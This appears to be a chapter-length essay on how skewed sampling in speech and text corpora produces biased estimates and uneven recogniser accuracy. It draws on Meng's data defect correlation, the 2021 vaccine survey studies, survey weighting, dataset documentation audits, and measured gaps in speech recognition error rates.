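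They classify 27 per cent of languages as "invisible giants" and say these have millions of speakers. But their definition requires only that a language be above the median in offline strength and below the median in online presence. Since most of the world's languages are small, many of these giants must be small too.

Counting text by language can also hide varieties within a language. Chittagonian, from south-eastern Bangladesh, has about 13 million speakers, many of whom regard it as a dialect of Bengali. In *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (2026), Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues found one model for it on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. They also found as many models for Breton, which has about 200,000 speakers, as for Igbo, which has about 31 million. These are counts of models, not text, but a Bengali corpus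 could contain no Chittagonian and still appear to cover Bangladesh.

### Conversations with AI assistants

People also write to AI assistants, and a provider that trains on their conversations gets text that web crawlers cannot reach. Someone who is afraid to post in public, or not interested in doing so, may still ask an assistant about a rash or a rent increase.

These logs can also include other people's writing. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that when an assistant fetches a web page for a user, the page's text may enter the conversation and then the training data. In September 2025, 10.6 per cent of popular websites blocked OpenAI's training crawler, while 6.5 per cent blocked the one that fetches pages for ChatGPT users. At least one site in 25 therefore blocked the first but not the second.

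Surveys of who uses assistants only partly show whose writing is in the logs, because participation bias affects the logs too. Suppose 60 per cent of graduates use an assistant and send 20 messages a week each, while 30 per cent of other adults use one and send five. A survey would show graduates as twice as likely to be users, but they would write eight times as many messages per head. Privacy terms could reduce that gap, because employers often pay for accounts whose conversations the provider agrees not to train on. That would keep much of what office workers write out of the training data.

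People may also write differently to a machine. Deas and colleagues cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that answered in mainstream English to ones that answered in AAL. If they also write to chatbots in mainstream English, the logs will include many AAL speakers but little AAL. The effect could be stronger for languages that assistants handle badly. A Chittagonian speaker who gets a useless answer will probably try again in Bengali or English, so the provider's logs will show almost no demand for Chittagonian.

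## Why a larger sample does not repair a skewed one

A person's speech enters a corpus only if the person gets past every step on the way. The chance of inclusion is therefore the chances at each step multiplied together:

chance of inclusion = chance of using the platform × chance that a user posts in public × chance that a collector finds and keeps a poster's speech

Each probability applies only to people who passed the previous step. The Pew Research Center platform figures are shares of all adults, online or not, so they already account for internet access. Multiplying them by an access rate would adjust for offline people twice.

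The table combines Pew's 2026 shares with invented rates for the other two steps.

| Platform and household income | Use it | Post in public (invented) | Found and kept (invented) | Chance of inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, under $30,000 | 77% | 5% | 50% | 1.9% |
| YouTube, $100,000 or more | 90% | 8% | 70% | 5.0% |
| TikTok, under $30,000 | 44% | 40% | 50% | 8.8% |
| TikTok, $100,000 or more | 29% | 40% | 70% | 8.1% |

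On YouTube, poorer adults are 0.38 times as likely as richer ones to be in the corpus, a larger gap than any single step produces. They are 0.86 times as likely to use the site, 0.63 times as likely to post and 0.71 times as likely to get through collection and filtering.

On TikTok the two income groups are almost equally represented, because poorer adults' heavier use of the app offsets their losses at the filter. Counting the speakers by income would therefore not reveal that the filter has removed half of the poorer posters, probably those whose speech an existing recogniser handles worst.

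These chances apply to people, but developers measure a corpus in hours, so participation bias also matters. If each richer YouTube poster uploaded twice as much as each poorer one, poorer adults would have 0.19 times as much speech per head as richer adults.

If the collector gathers twice as many YouTube videos by the same method, both groups' hours double and the ratio between them stays the same.

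### What a large skewed sample is worth

For one common use of a sample, estimating an average, Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gave an exact formula for the error:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

The error is the sample's average minus the population's, and *f* is the share of the population in the sample. The standard deviation σ measures how much people in the population differ on the quantity. The correlation ρ is between that quantity and membership in the sample, coded as 1 for people in the sample and 0 for everyone else. Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation.

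The formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds however people got into the sample. The sample's error equals the covariance between inclusion and the quantity, divided by *f*. That covariance is ρ times the standard deviation of the quantity, σ, times the standard deviation of inclusion, √(f(1 − f)). Dividing by *f* gives the expression above.

Take the share of American adults who pronounce *cot* and *caught* alike, and suppose the true figure is half. Scoring each person 1 or 0 makes σ equal to 0.5. Suppose 10 million of the country's 260 million adults have posted speech that ended up in a corpus. Then (1 − f)/f is 250 million divided by 10 million, or 25, and its square root is 5. With a correlation of 0.005, the error is

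0.005 × 5 × 0.5 = 0.0125

or 1.25 percentage points. A simple random sample of 1,600 people has a standard error of 0.5/√1,600, which is also 0.0125. The 10 million posters are therefore worth about 1,600 random respondents, and 1,600 is their effective sample size, the size of a simple random sample that would give an estimate of the same accuracy.

A correlation of 0.005 here means that the corpus includes 3.94 per cent of people who merge the two vowels and 3.75 per cent of those who keep them apart, a difference in behaviour that would be hard to notice. An analyst who treated the 10 million as a random sample would report a margin of error of 0.03 points, about a fortieth of the actual error. Meng warns that more data can make analysts more confident in a wrong estimate.

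The figure of 0.005 is realistic for at least one kind of behaviour. Meng compared a large online survey with the result of the 2016 American presidential election and estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between planning to vote for Donald Trump and reporting that plan. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, 1 per cent of eligible voters, give an estimate about as accurate as answers from 400 people chosen at random.

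### What would make it worth more

For a large population, the effective size is very nearly

f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ²

Sample size enters the formula only as a share of the population. Ten million posters from a country of 260 million are as informative as 100,000 posters from a country of 2.6 million, if the correlation is the same. For a random sample, the population's size hardly matters, because random selection keeps the correlation close to zero, typically around 0.00006 for 260 million people.

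Improving the selection helps more than adding data. Halving the correlation in the *cot* and *caught* example would raise the effective size from 1,600 to 6,400. Reaching 6,400 at the old correlation would require increasing the sample from 10 million posters to 36 million.

Even that comparison overstates the benefit of a larger corpus, because it assumes that the correlation stays constant as the corpus grows. If the collector doubles the corpus by the same method, people who merge the vowels still make up 51.25 per cent of it, so the error is still 1.25 points, even though the reported margin of error shrinks. The square-root factor falls from 5 to about 3.5, but the correlation rises from 0.005 to about 0.0072 and offsets the decrease.

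A larger dataset does help when it covers most of a population. If the correlation between being included and the value being measured is 0.005, records on 80 per cent of people give an estimate as accurate as a random sample of 160,000. No corpus of public posts comes near that coverage.

Meng also points out that nobody can calculate the correlation from the sample alone, because everyone in it has been included. The calculation needs an outside figure for the whole population. Such figures are rare for speech, but a very good one existed for vaccination for a few months in 2021.

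### The vaccine surveys

*Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's (CDC) published running count of adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi Group invited a random selection of Facebook's active users to take its survey. The Census Bureau texted and emailed households for its Household Pulse survey. The news site Axios and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed a standing panel that Ipsos had recruited by post from a list of addresses.

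| Survey | Typical number of responses | Overestimate in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 4 points |

By April, the Facebook survey's roughly 250,000 weekly responses had an effective sample size of less than 10, meaning they were about as accurate as a random sample that small. An estimate of this kind from a random sample of 10 people is typically off by about 16 percentage points.

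A smaller survey can be just as wrong. Bradley and colleagues found that two of three other small or medium-sized online surveys also missed the CDC's figure. The Axios–Ipsos interval contained that figure in 10 of 11 waves, partly because the panel was better and partly because a survey of 1,000 people has an appropriately wide margin of error.

*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) found that the Facebook survey overestimated vaccination in India by 37 percentage points on average, compared with 12 in the United States over a similar period of the vaccine campaign. The Indian survey's 25,000 weekly responses gave an estimate only as accurate as a random sample of about two people would.

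The correlation was smaller in India, at about 0.004 compared with 0.008, but the square-root factor was more than six times as large because the Indian survey reached a far smaller fraction of a far larger population. A corpus of Bengali, which has hundreds of millions of speakers but few people who post online, is in a similar position.

### What the formula leaves out

Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who helped run the Facebook survey, objected to this way of judging it in *Big data, big problems*. They agreed that the survey overestimated vaccination, but said that it was built to detect local changes and that a constant bias has little effect on a trend. They also estimated how large a random sample would have to be to rank the states by vaccination rate as well as their survey did. It would have needed nearly 4,000 people in late March 2021, when the states were still close together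 and hard to rank, and 15,000 to 20,000 by summer, whereas a random sample of ten would leave most states with no respondents.

Bradley and colleagues replied in their published paper that the survey got changes wrong too, because it overstated how fast vaccination was rising. Both sides have a point, but the later evidence favours the survey's designers on this question. Yang and colleagues estimated that the survey's median effective sample size was about 10,000 for the week-to-week change in American vaccination and about 2,000 for the gap between women and men, compared with 15 for the level of vaccination. The two larger figures support the argument in *Bit by Bit* that unrepresentative data can be good for comparisons, though neither is close to the 250,000 people who answered.

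Reinhart and Tibshirani also object that the formula assumes accurate answers. If some people falsely say they have been vaccinated, an analyst who works backwards from the total error will attribute all of it to how people were selected, when false reporting caused part of it. Corpora have the same problem when transcribers tidy up dialect, because a count of the verbs that speakers leave out will be too low even in a random set of recordings.

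Meng's formula concerns estimates of a population's average, and it bears only indirectly on a model's accuracy. It has no term for the similarities between groups or for whether a small group's recordings are enough to train on. Adding recordings of young people can make a recogniser better at understanding old people, because the two groups share nearly all their words and most of their sounds. A group that makes up 1 per cent of a million-hour corpus still has 10,000 hours in it, which may be plenty.

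Collecting more platform data with the same skew does not correct estimates about people in general, such as how common a pronunciation is or a recogniser's average word error rate across all adults. The problem also affects models indirectly, because they learn how common each sequence of words is, and more text with the same skew only makes a wrong estimate more precise.

### Weighting

Survey researchers deal with a known skew by weighting. Suppose 60 of the 1,000 speakers in a corpus are over 65, but people over 65 make up 22 per cent of the population. Each older speaker gets a weight of 22/6, or 3.67, and each younger one gets 78/94, or 0.83. The older speakers then count for 220 people and the younger ones for 780.

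Weighting the corpus by age can work well. Suppose 70 per cent of older people and 40 per cent of younger people use a regional word, which makes 46.6 per cent of everyone. The unweighted corpus gives 41.8 per cent, and the weighted one gives the right answer, provided that the speakers in each age group are typical of that group.

In post-stratification, the analyst divides the population into cells, finds each cell's share of the population, and weights the sample to match. The paper *balance* (2023) describes a software package for weighting survey data and lists this method among the most common.

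Relying on a few speakers reduces the effective sample size. The statistician Leslie Kish's formula for the effective size divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of the squared weights. In the example, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 1,454, so the effective size is 1,000,000/1,454, or about 688. The table gives the effective size for corpora of 1,000 speakers with different numbers of older people.

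| Speakers over 65 | Weight of each | Weight of each younger speaker | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1,000 |
| 60 | 3.67 | 0.83 | 688 |
| 10 | 22.0 | 0.79 | 183 |
| 1 | 220 | 0.78 | 20 |
| 0 | None exists | | |

An effective size of 688 is also valid only if the weights have removed all the bias. The measure that put the Facebook survey below 10 includes any bias that remains. The figure of 688 applies to estimates for the whole population, and estimates for older people still rest on only 60 of them, whatever their weight.

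Meng extended the formula to weighted samples by including a factor for the error that weighting adds. With these weights, the error grows by about 21 per cent if the correlation stays the same, so the weights have to cut the correlation by more than 17 per cent to reduce the error. Meng thinks weighting often reduces error, but has only a remote chance of bringing the correlation down to the level of a random sample.

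### Where weighting fails

Weighting cannot represent a group that has no speakers in the corpus, and dividing speakers by more characteristics quickly produces such groups. Four age bands, two sexes, four income brackets and fifty states make 1,600 groups, so a corpus of 1,000 speakers must leave at least 600 of them empty. Weighting on each characteristic separately avoids this, but it can still miss combinations such as old, poor people.

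Pollsters can fill empty cells by using a statistical model to predict them from similar cells. *PoSSUM* (2025), a protocol for polling social media users with the help of AI models, does this. It assumes that, among people in the same cell, being in the sample is unrelated to the answer, and it warns that selection effects will probably remain. This kind of prediction can supply a missing percentage but not recordings, so it gives a developer who has no speakers of a dialect nothing to train on.

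Weighting also requires knowing which cell each person belongs to. Platform data seldom includes that, so researchers often use software to guess it. *Demographic Inference and Representative Population Estimates from Multilingual Social Media Data* (2019) inferred the age and gender of social media users, weighted them by those traits, and got notably better estimates of how many people live in each region. This is encouraging, but population is easier to estimate than speech, and the voice software that labelled podcast speakers was much worse at identifying age than sex.

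Selecting posts for the information needed to correct a skew can add another skew. A researcher who wants to weight by region might keep only posts that carry a location, but *Correcting Sociodemographic Selection Biases for Population Prediction from Social Media* (2019) notes that this favours certain ages and genders.

Profiles can be wrong as well as blank. Facebook weighted its Indian survey by the age and sex listed on people's profiles. Men made up 84 per cent of respondents before weighting and 66 per cent afterwards, compared with 52 per cent in the census. Yang and colleagues suspect that the profiles often disagreed with what respondents said about themselves, because people in India share phones and accounts and some deliberately give the wrong gender.

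Facebook didn't weight by education. In the weighted Indian sample, 74 per cent of people had been to college, compared with 13 per cent of adults in the census. In the American survey, people with no more than a high school education made up 21 per cent of the weighted sample but 39 per cent of the population.

Even with the right cells and labels, weighting does not remove the bias if the people who post use language differently from members of their group who don't. In the earlier example, 70 per cent of older people use a regional word. Suppose that only 50 per cent of the older people who post videos use it, because they are more likely to have moved around or to be speaking carefully to strangers. The unweighted corpus now gives 40.6 per cent for the whole population, and the weighted one gives 42.2 per cent. The true figure is still 46.6 per cent, so weighting closes only about a quarter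 of the gap. It counts each of the 60 older speakers 3.67 times, but as a group they use the word less often than the older people they represent.

The Household Pulse seems to have had this problem. It weighted its sample to match the population on education and race, but still overestimated vaccination by 14 points. Bradley and colleagues suggest that it may have had too few rural people and the wrong political mix, neither of which its weights adjusted for.

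Their most useful experiment for corpus builders took the Axios–Ipsos answers from one week in March and weighted them only by age and gender, roughly as Facebook did. The panel then overestimated vaccination by 2 percentage points, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey at the time. The weighting was about equally crude in both cases, so most of the difference must come from who was in the sample. Ipsos gave tablets and internet access to people who had none at home. Only 21 of them were in the sample that week, but leaving them out increased the error by half a point.

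## How auditors find out who is missing

Weighting requires knowing which group each speaker belongs to. Auditors, who examine finished corpora, need the same information even to notice that a group is missing, but platform data seldom includes it.

*Sound Check* (Agnew, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) identified 175 audio datasets used in a year of research papers on music, speech and sound, and examined nine of the largest and most used in detail. None of the nine includes speakers' race, disability or sexual orientation. Only Common Voice and VCTK give ages, and both consist of people reading sentences aloud for the project. Corpora taken from online platforms are the most likely to miss people and the hardest to check. GigaSpeech, for example, which draws on YouTube, podcasts and audiobooks, gives only the language.

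Auditors can read what the builder wrote about the corpus, use what speakers said about themselves, guess from the recordings or transcripts, or ask people who know the language to listen.

### What builders write down

In 2018 Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed that anyone releasing a language dataset should publish a data statement describing the speakers, the annotators, the setting and the reasons for choosing the material. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for all kinds of datasets, borrowing the idea from the electronics industry. A datasheet describes a dataset's purpose, creation, contents, suitable uses and maintainers.

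Papakyriakopoulos, Bourke and colleagues (2023), in *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making*, added questions for speech datasets. They ask builders how many hours, speakers and words the dataset has for each linguistic group, how they defined the groups, and how much speech they collected but left out, and why. For platform data, breaking down the excluded speech by group would show whom the filters had removed.

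Few dataset builders describe their speakers in detail. In *Right the docs*, Reid and Williams (2023) checked the documentation of nine voice datasets against a list of 41 items. Eight gave speakers' gender, two gave accent, only one gave nationality or age, and none gave education. The sample was small and chosen for variety, but larger audits since then have found similar gaps.

In *Ethical and Technical Limits of Deepfake Speech Datasets* (2026), Staněk, Trnovská and colleagues examined 39 datasets of genuine and synthetic speech that developers use to train software to detect faked voices. Only 19 gave the numbers of both male and female speakers. Information on speakers' age, accent, ethnicity and disability was almost entirely absent, and 25 of the 39 covered a single language, usually English or Chinese. A detector could mistake an unfamiliar accent for a fake, and researchers could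 not use these datasets to measure how often that happens.

Arabic speech datasets have the same pattern. Sullivan, Elmadany and colleagues (2026) brought together 31 of them and found that builders recorded gender most often and age sometimes. They rarely recorded education, class or whether a speaker came from a rural or urban area, which matters a great deal for dialect. Completed fields can also mislead, because some builders used "location" for where the speaker came from and others for where the recording took place. A Moroccan recorded in Dubai could therefore count as a Gulf speaker.

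### What speakers say about themselves

A speaker's own description is usually the best evidence, but it depends on the choices the form offers and whether the speaker feels safe answering. Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues (2026), in *Queer inclusion in speech datasets*, looked for LGBTQIA+ people in six English speech datasets. They could use only gender labels because none of the datasets recorded sexual orientation, so they could find gay and bisexual speakers only if those speakers were also transgender or non-binary.

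| Dataset | Speakers | Measurably queer speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Common Voice | 94,911 | 0% |
| Casual Conversations v2 | about 5,567 | 1.44% |
| Fair-speech | 593 | 0% |
| Edinburgh accents corpus | 122 | 0.82% |
| English Dialects | 120 | 0% |
| L2-ARCTIC | 24 | 0% |

A zero is more informative in a large dataset than in a small one. If a group makes up a share *p* of the people a builder might recruit, a random sample of *n* people contains none of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1 per cent, a sample of 24 would miss the group 79 per cent of the time and a sample of 120 would miss it 30 per cent of the time. The 0.82 per cent in the Edinburgh corpus is one person. The zeros for the two smallest datasets are therefore weak evidence of how their builders recruited, but chance can't explain a zero among 94,911 speakers.

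Sheppard and colleagues suggest that openly identifying as queer exposes people to discrimination and surveillance. Common Voice's form may also have lowered the count of transgender speakers. It lists "transgender" as an alternative to "male" and "female", so a trans woman who chooses "female" isn't counted as transgender. A study that Sheppard and colleagues cite found between 8 and 86 speakers, depending on the language, in the "other" category of an earlier version of Common Voice.

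Some non-binary people took part in Fair-speech, but the builders removed their recordings because there were too few, in order "to not show skewed results". An auditor who looked only at the released files would conclude that no non-binary people had taken part.

People also leave questions blank. *A Data Perspective on Ethical Challenges in Voice Biometrics Research* (Leschanowsky, Rusti and colleagues, 2025) examines the data behind speaker recognition, the technology that identifies people by voice. Mixer, one of the main collections, contains recorded telephone calls and interviews and has fields for speakers' education, occupation, ethnicity, height, weight and smoking. About 99 per cent of speakers have no entry for their degree, and more than 80 per cent have none for smoking.

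### Guessing from voices and words

When nobody has asked speakers about their backgrounds, auditors and corpus builders sometimes guess. VoxCeleb, a collection of YouTube clips of celebrities, uses nationality taken from Wikipedia to indicate accent. Nationality can be a misleading guide to accent because people may grow up outside their country of citizenship, and actors can change their accents.

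When researchers share a collection, its gaps affect many studies. Leschanowsky and colleagues reviewed 673 papers from 2012 to 2021 and found that more than half of the evaluations in the last two years of that period used the first VoxCeleb release. Many relied on a test set of 40 people, mostly American men, whose names all begin with E.

Software can label every speaker in a large corpus, but its errors are most misleading for groups that are nearly absent. Suppose a program recognises 90 per cent of older speakers correctly and mistakes 5 per cent of younger speakers for older ones. If older speakers make up less than 5 per cent of the corpus, most of the people it labels as older will be younger.

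| True share of older speakers | Share the program labels older | Labels of "older" that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 23.7% | 16% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 33% |
| 2% | 6.7% | 73% |
| 0% | 5.0% | 100% |

The program is nearly right about a corpus that matches the population and badly wrong about one with hardly any older people. An auditor who knows both error rates can correct for them:

true share = (labelled share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

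For the third row, this gives (0.067 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 2 per cent. But if the real false alarm rate on these recordings is 6 per cent instead of 5, the true share is 0.8 per cent. Auditors therefore need error rates measured on the same kind of recording, so they must find out the true ages of some speakers. The classifier that searched web text for African American Language was wrong about most of the texts it picked out, and the people who checked the podcast speakers' age labels were themselves guessing.

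Auditors can also count how often speakers mention particular groups in transcripts. Agnew and colleagues did this for eight of their nine datasets, and "man" was 2 to 10 times as frequent as "woman" in all of them except Common Voice. Words for women were also more closely associated with family, "baby" and "beauty", and words for men with "dead" and "power". A model may learn these stereotypes. The counts are good evidence of whom people talk about but weak evidence of who is talking, because speakers may be reading someone else's words, as when a woman reads a Victorian novel for LibriVox, a library of volunteer audiobooks.

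Dialect is easier to guess from words, at least in Arabic, where Modern Standard Arabic and the spoken dialects differ considerably in vocabulary. Sullivan and colleagues used a program that scores how dialectal a transcript is. In about 1,150 hours of Al Jazeera broadcasts, it rated only about 1 per cent of the utterances (around 11 hours) as mostly dialect. A second program's results correlated with these at 0.91, but it used the same transcripts, so any mistake in them would affect both. Neither program can detect a regional pronunciation that the spelling doesn't show, or a dialect word that a transcriber has replaced with a standard one.

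### Asking people who speak the language

In *Data Quality Issues in Multilingual Speech Datasets*, Google researchers Lau, Chen and colleagues (2025) checked three multilingual collections, which were Common Voice, recordings from the European Parliament, and FLEURS, for which people read translated Wikipedia sentences aloud. Native speakers who together covered about 40 languages volunteered as reviewers. Each reviewed 100 random sentences, with the audio, from each collection that included their language. The researchers combined these reviews with automatic measurements and language classifiers.

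Auditors found several varieties missing from datasets that appeared to include them, and a count of languages would not have revealed the gaps. The Cantonese part of FLEURS contained no written Cantonese, because its text was in the formal written Chinese used in Hong Kong, which is based largely on Mandarin. Almost 99 per cent of the sentences labelled Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic. The Fula recordings included only the variety spoken in Senegal, although the Guinean variety has more speakers. The Cape Verdean Creole recordings came only from the southern islands.

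Talking to contributors can also explain a gap. Contributors to the Common Voice recordings of Taiwanese Southern Min told Lau and colleagues that they had printed every prompt in two scripts so that more people could take part. The repetition had looked like a mistake. The contributors explained that most speakers can't read the language well, and that those who can are used to different scripts. A project that records people reading aloud will still miss anyone who can read neither script.

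Listening is slow, so auditors check small samples. A variety that makes up 1 per cent of the recordings has about a 37 per cent chance of being missing from a sample of 100. A listener who hears none of it in that sample can be reasonably confident only that it makes up less than about 3 per cent of the recordings. She also has to know which varieties to expect. Someone from the southern islands of Cape Verde, for example, might not notice that a dataset has no northern speakers.

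Listeners can also catch errors in the software builders use to filter clips. Sullivan and colleagues asked a native Arabic speaker to check about 200 sampled utterances and found that automatic measures of audio quality sometimes gave low scores to emotional or religious speech that the listener rated highly. A builder who discarded low-scoring clips would lose some of the most expressive speakers.

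### Hours, clips and speakers

Two auditors can reach opposite conclusions about the same corpus because they counted different things. Lau and colleagues' figures are for Common Voice version 17.

| Language | Hours | Speakers | Hours per speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda | 2,384 | 1,131 | 2.11 |
| Belarusian | 1,765 | 8,291 | 0.21 |
| Swahili | 1,085 | 1,452 | 0.75 |
| Chinese (China) | 1,061 | 7,005 | 0.15 |
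| Macedonian | 23 | 19 | 1.20 |
| Bulgarian | 21 | 134 | 0.15 |

Kinyarwanda has a third more hours than Belarusian but about a seventh as many speakers. Macedonian and Bulgarian have almost the same amount of speech, but one has 19 speakers and the other 134. Nineteen people can't represent a country's ages, regions and social classes, though 134 might. A few of the 1,131 Kinyarwanda speakers may also have recorded most of the hours, which an average per speaker would hide.

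Hours can also include silence. The Taiwanese Southern Min recordings total 21 hours, but less than half of that is speech. Counting clips is worse, since half the clips in that language are shorter than 2.5 seconds. Lau and colleagues recommend counting transcribed words to compare amounts of training data. Word counts help a developer judge whether there is enough speech to learn from, but they don't show how many people supplied it.

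Gender balance can also depend on whether auditors count speakers, speaking time or recordings. In MASC, an Arabic corpus from YouTube, men make up 74 per cent of the main speakers and 79 per cent of the speaking time. Switchboard, an older American collection of telephone calls, has roughly equal numbers of male and female speakers. But in some releases a few people took part in more than 30 calls while the average was 10, so the recordings may not be balanced.

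Adding up speakers across datasets can count the same people more than once. Four of the 39 deepfake datasets list 107 speakers each, 46 men and 61 women. These are almost certainly the same 107 people, but adding the four counts gives 428. Staněk and colleagues found that many of the datasets take their genuine speech from the same few corpora, but that the documentation seldom identifies which speakers were used. Testing a detector on a second dataset may therefore mean testing it on voices from its training data.

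### The risk of asking

To show that transgender people, migrants or people with a speech impairment are missing, an auditor has to know who belongs to those groups. But attaching that label to a recording can harm the speaker, because voices are hard to anonymise. Sheppard and colleagues advise caution about collecting recordings labelled by sexual orientation or gender identity, since someone could use them to build software that picks out similar voices.

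Researchers have already reused less dangerous labels in this way, using the personal details in Mixer to develop programs that estimate a speaker's age or identify smokers. The participants agreed to record telephone calls years before a few minutes of speech were enough to clone a voice, and Leschanowsky and colleagues ask whether the participants would agree today.

Sullivan and colleagues used only the personal details that corpus builders had already published, because they considered it intrusive to infer gender, education or class from a voice. This protects the speakers, but it leaves an auditor unable to tell who is missing from a corpus that lacks these details, as most platform data does.

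Another approach is to let speakers control the labels. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues recommend that people describe themselves and separately agree to the release of what they say. A corpus of gender-expansive speech from the American mid-Atlantic goes further by requiring anyone who wants the recordings to first meet the lead researcher and explain why. Sheppard and colleagues compared this corpus and another dataset by queer researchers with six other datasets. Both recruited speakers through social media and let them describe their gender in their own words, and the mid-Atlantic corpus also recruited by word of mouth. Together they have 34 speakers, enough to study some features of speech but far too few to represent a population.

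A builder could also collect the details privately and publish only totals for each group. An outsider could then see who was missing without learning which recording belonged to whom. Very small groups would still need protection, since a total of one, as in the Edinburgh corpus, may let an acquaintance identify the person. Outsiders would also have to trust the builder's count, and they couldn't use totals to measure how accurately a recogniser transcribes each group's speech.

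Developers can use Fair-speech and Casual Conversations to find out which groups a recogniser serves badly, because each recording comes with the speaker's own self-description. Their licences let developers test models on the recordings but not train on them. These tests don't reveal who is in the recogniser's training corpus. They also work only for groups in the test set, and Fair-speech includes no children or non-binary people.

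## What under-representation does to a model

Tests on Fair-speech and similar datasets can't show why a recogniser transcribes some speakers badly. Too little training speech from those speakers is one possible cause. Their test recordings may also be noisier, or the human transcripts may follow spelling rules that the recogniser doesn't. To show that missing speakers cause the errors, a researcher has to change the training data, keep everything else the same and measure the errors again.

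### How error falls as data grow

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, model the error on a group *g* as the sum of three parts. In simplified notation:

error on *g* ≈ *a*/*n*ₐᵣₒᵤₚ^*p* + *b*/*n*ₜₒₜₐₗ^*q* + *c*

The first part shrinks as the group's own training examples increase, and the second shrinks as the total from all groups increases. The constants *a* and *b* set the size of those two parts, and *p* and *q* set how quickly they shrink. The constant *c* is the error that remains however much data the developer adds. All five can differ between groups. The formula applies only above some minimum number of examples, so it doesn't cover a group that is absent.

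Suppose a speech corpus has 10,000 hours, of which 100 come from speakers of a dialect. Let *a* and *b* be 1, *p* and *q* be 0.4, and *c* be 0.05, for dialect speakers and everyone else alike. The word error rate (WER) for dialect speakers is then

1/100^0.4 + 1/10,000^0.4 + 0.05 = 0.1585 + 0.0251 + 0.05 = 0.2336

or 23.4 per cent. The table shows what happens when the developer adds more speech.

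| Training data | WER, dialect speakers | WER, other speakers |
|---|---|---|
| The original 10,000 hours | 23.4% | 10.0% |
| Plus 900 hours of the dialect | 13.7% | 9.9% |
| Plus 900 hours from other speakers | 23.3% | 9.9% |
| Plus 90,000 hours from other speakers | 21.8% | 7.0% |
| Plus 90,000 hours in the original proportions | 12.3% | 7.0% |

In this example, 900 hours of dialect speech help dialect speakers almost as much as making the whole corpus ten times larger. The larger corpus leaves their share at 1 per cent but cuts the gap between them and other speakers from about 13 points to about 5. A bigger corpus with the same skew can therefore improve a recogniser, even though it doesn't improve an estimate of how common a pronunciation is.

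The constants in the example are invented, and real ones vary widely. Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five datasets, none of them speech. For a photo classifier, nearly all the improvement came from the group's own examples. In three of the five datasets, including one of book reviews, the part that depends on the total number of examples was larger and shrank faster.

The book review model predicted star ratings. With the constants fitted for history books, a training set of 25,000 reviews that includes 5,000 of history books gives an average error of 0.571 stars. Doubling the history reviews while keeping the total at 25,000 reduces the error by less than 0.001 stars, while adding 25,000 reviews of fantasy novels reduces it by 0.033. Rolf and colleagues caution that quite different constants can fit the same data, so these numbers are rough. Still, a group's own examples don't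 always matter more than the total number of examples.

A dialect that shares most of its sounds and words with the majority's speech may behave like the history reviews, because the recogniser can learn most of what it needs from other speakers, while a dialect with very different sounds may behave more like the photographs.

The formula also implies that, if groups differ only in size, the training set with the lowest average error gives the smallest groups more than their share of the population. With *p* at 0.4, a group that makes up 10 per cent of the population should supply about 17 per cent of the data, because at 10 per cent an extra hour of its speech reduces average error more than an extra hour of the majority's. Weighting a small group's examples more heavily also helped in some of the experiments, but less than collecting a better mix.

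### Error gaps in speech recognition

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known measurement of a gap in recognition accuracy between groups of speakers. It tested the recognisers of Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on 19.8 hours of interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans, with the recordings matched by age and gender. The average word error rate was 35 per cent for Black speakers and 19 per cent for white speakers. Microsoft's recogniser had the lowest rates, at 27 and 15 per cent, and Apple's the highest, at 45 and 23. At least half the words were wrong in 23 per cent of the recordings of Black speakers and 1.6 per cent of those of white speakers.

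The Black speakers came from three places. Koenecke and colleagues counted features of African American Language (AAL) in 50 recordings from each place and found that error rates among these speakers rose with their use of AAL.

| Place | Speakers | Median WER | AAL features per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeville, North Carolina | Black | 38% | 19 |
| Washington, DC | Black | 31% | 9 |
| Rochester, New York | Black | 20% | 5 |
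| Sacramento, California | White | 18% | Not counted |
| Humboldt County, California | White | 15% | Not counted |

Koenecke and colleagues then looked for the part of the recogniser responsible for the gap. Vocabulary didn't explain it, since each system knew 98 to 99 per cent of the words that either group used. Word order didn't explain it either, at least on average. They couldn't inspect the companies' language models, so they used public ones such as OpenAI's GPT-2, which predicted the Black speakers' words slightly better than the white speakers'. GPT-2 gave "he a pastor" a much lower probability than "he's a pastor", but the Black speakers also used fewer different words, which made their speech easier to predict overall. When Black and white speakers said identical phrases, the gap was just as large. Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the recognisers were bad at matching Black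 speakers' sounds to words, which points to a shortage of recordings more than a shortage of text.

Companies have since replaced those systems with much larger ones. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of English recordings, mostly of people speaking English as a second language. In each set, they compared a standard American or British accent with the accent that had the highest average WER. The average gap in WER ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish English, to 26, for Vietnamese-accented English. The gap narrowed reliably over the period in only two sets, and in one of those, the set with Irish speakers, the newest recogniser was back at the average gap.

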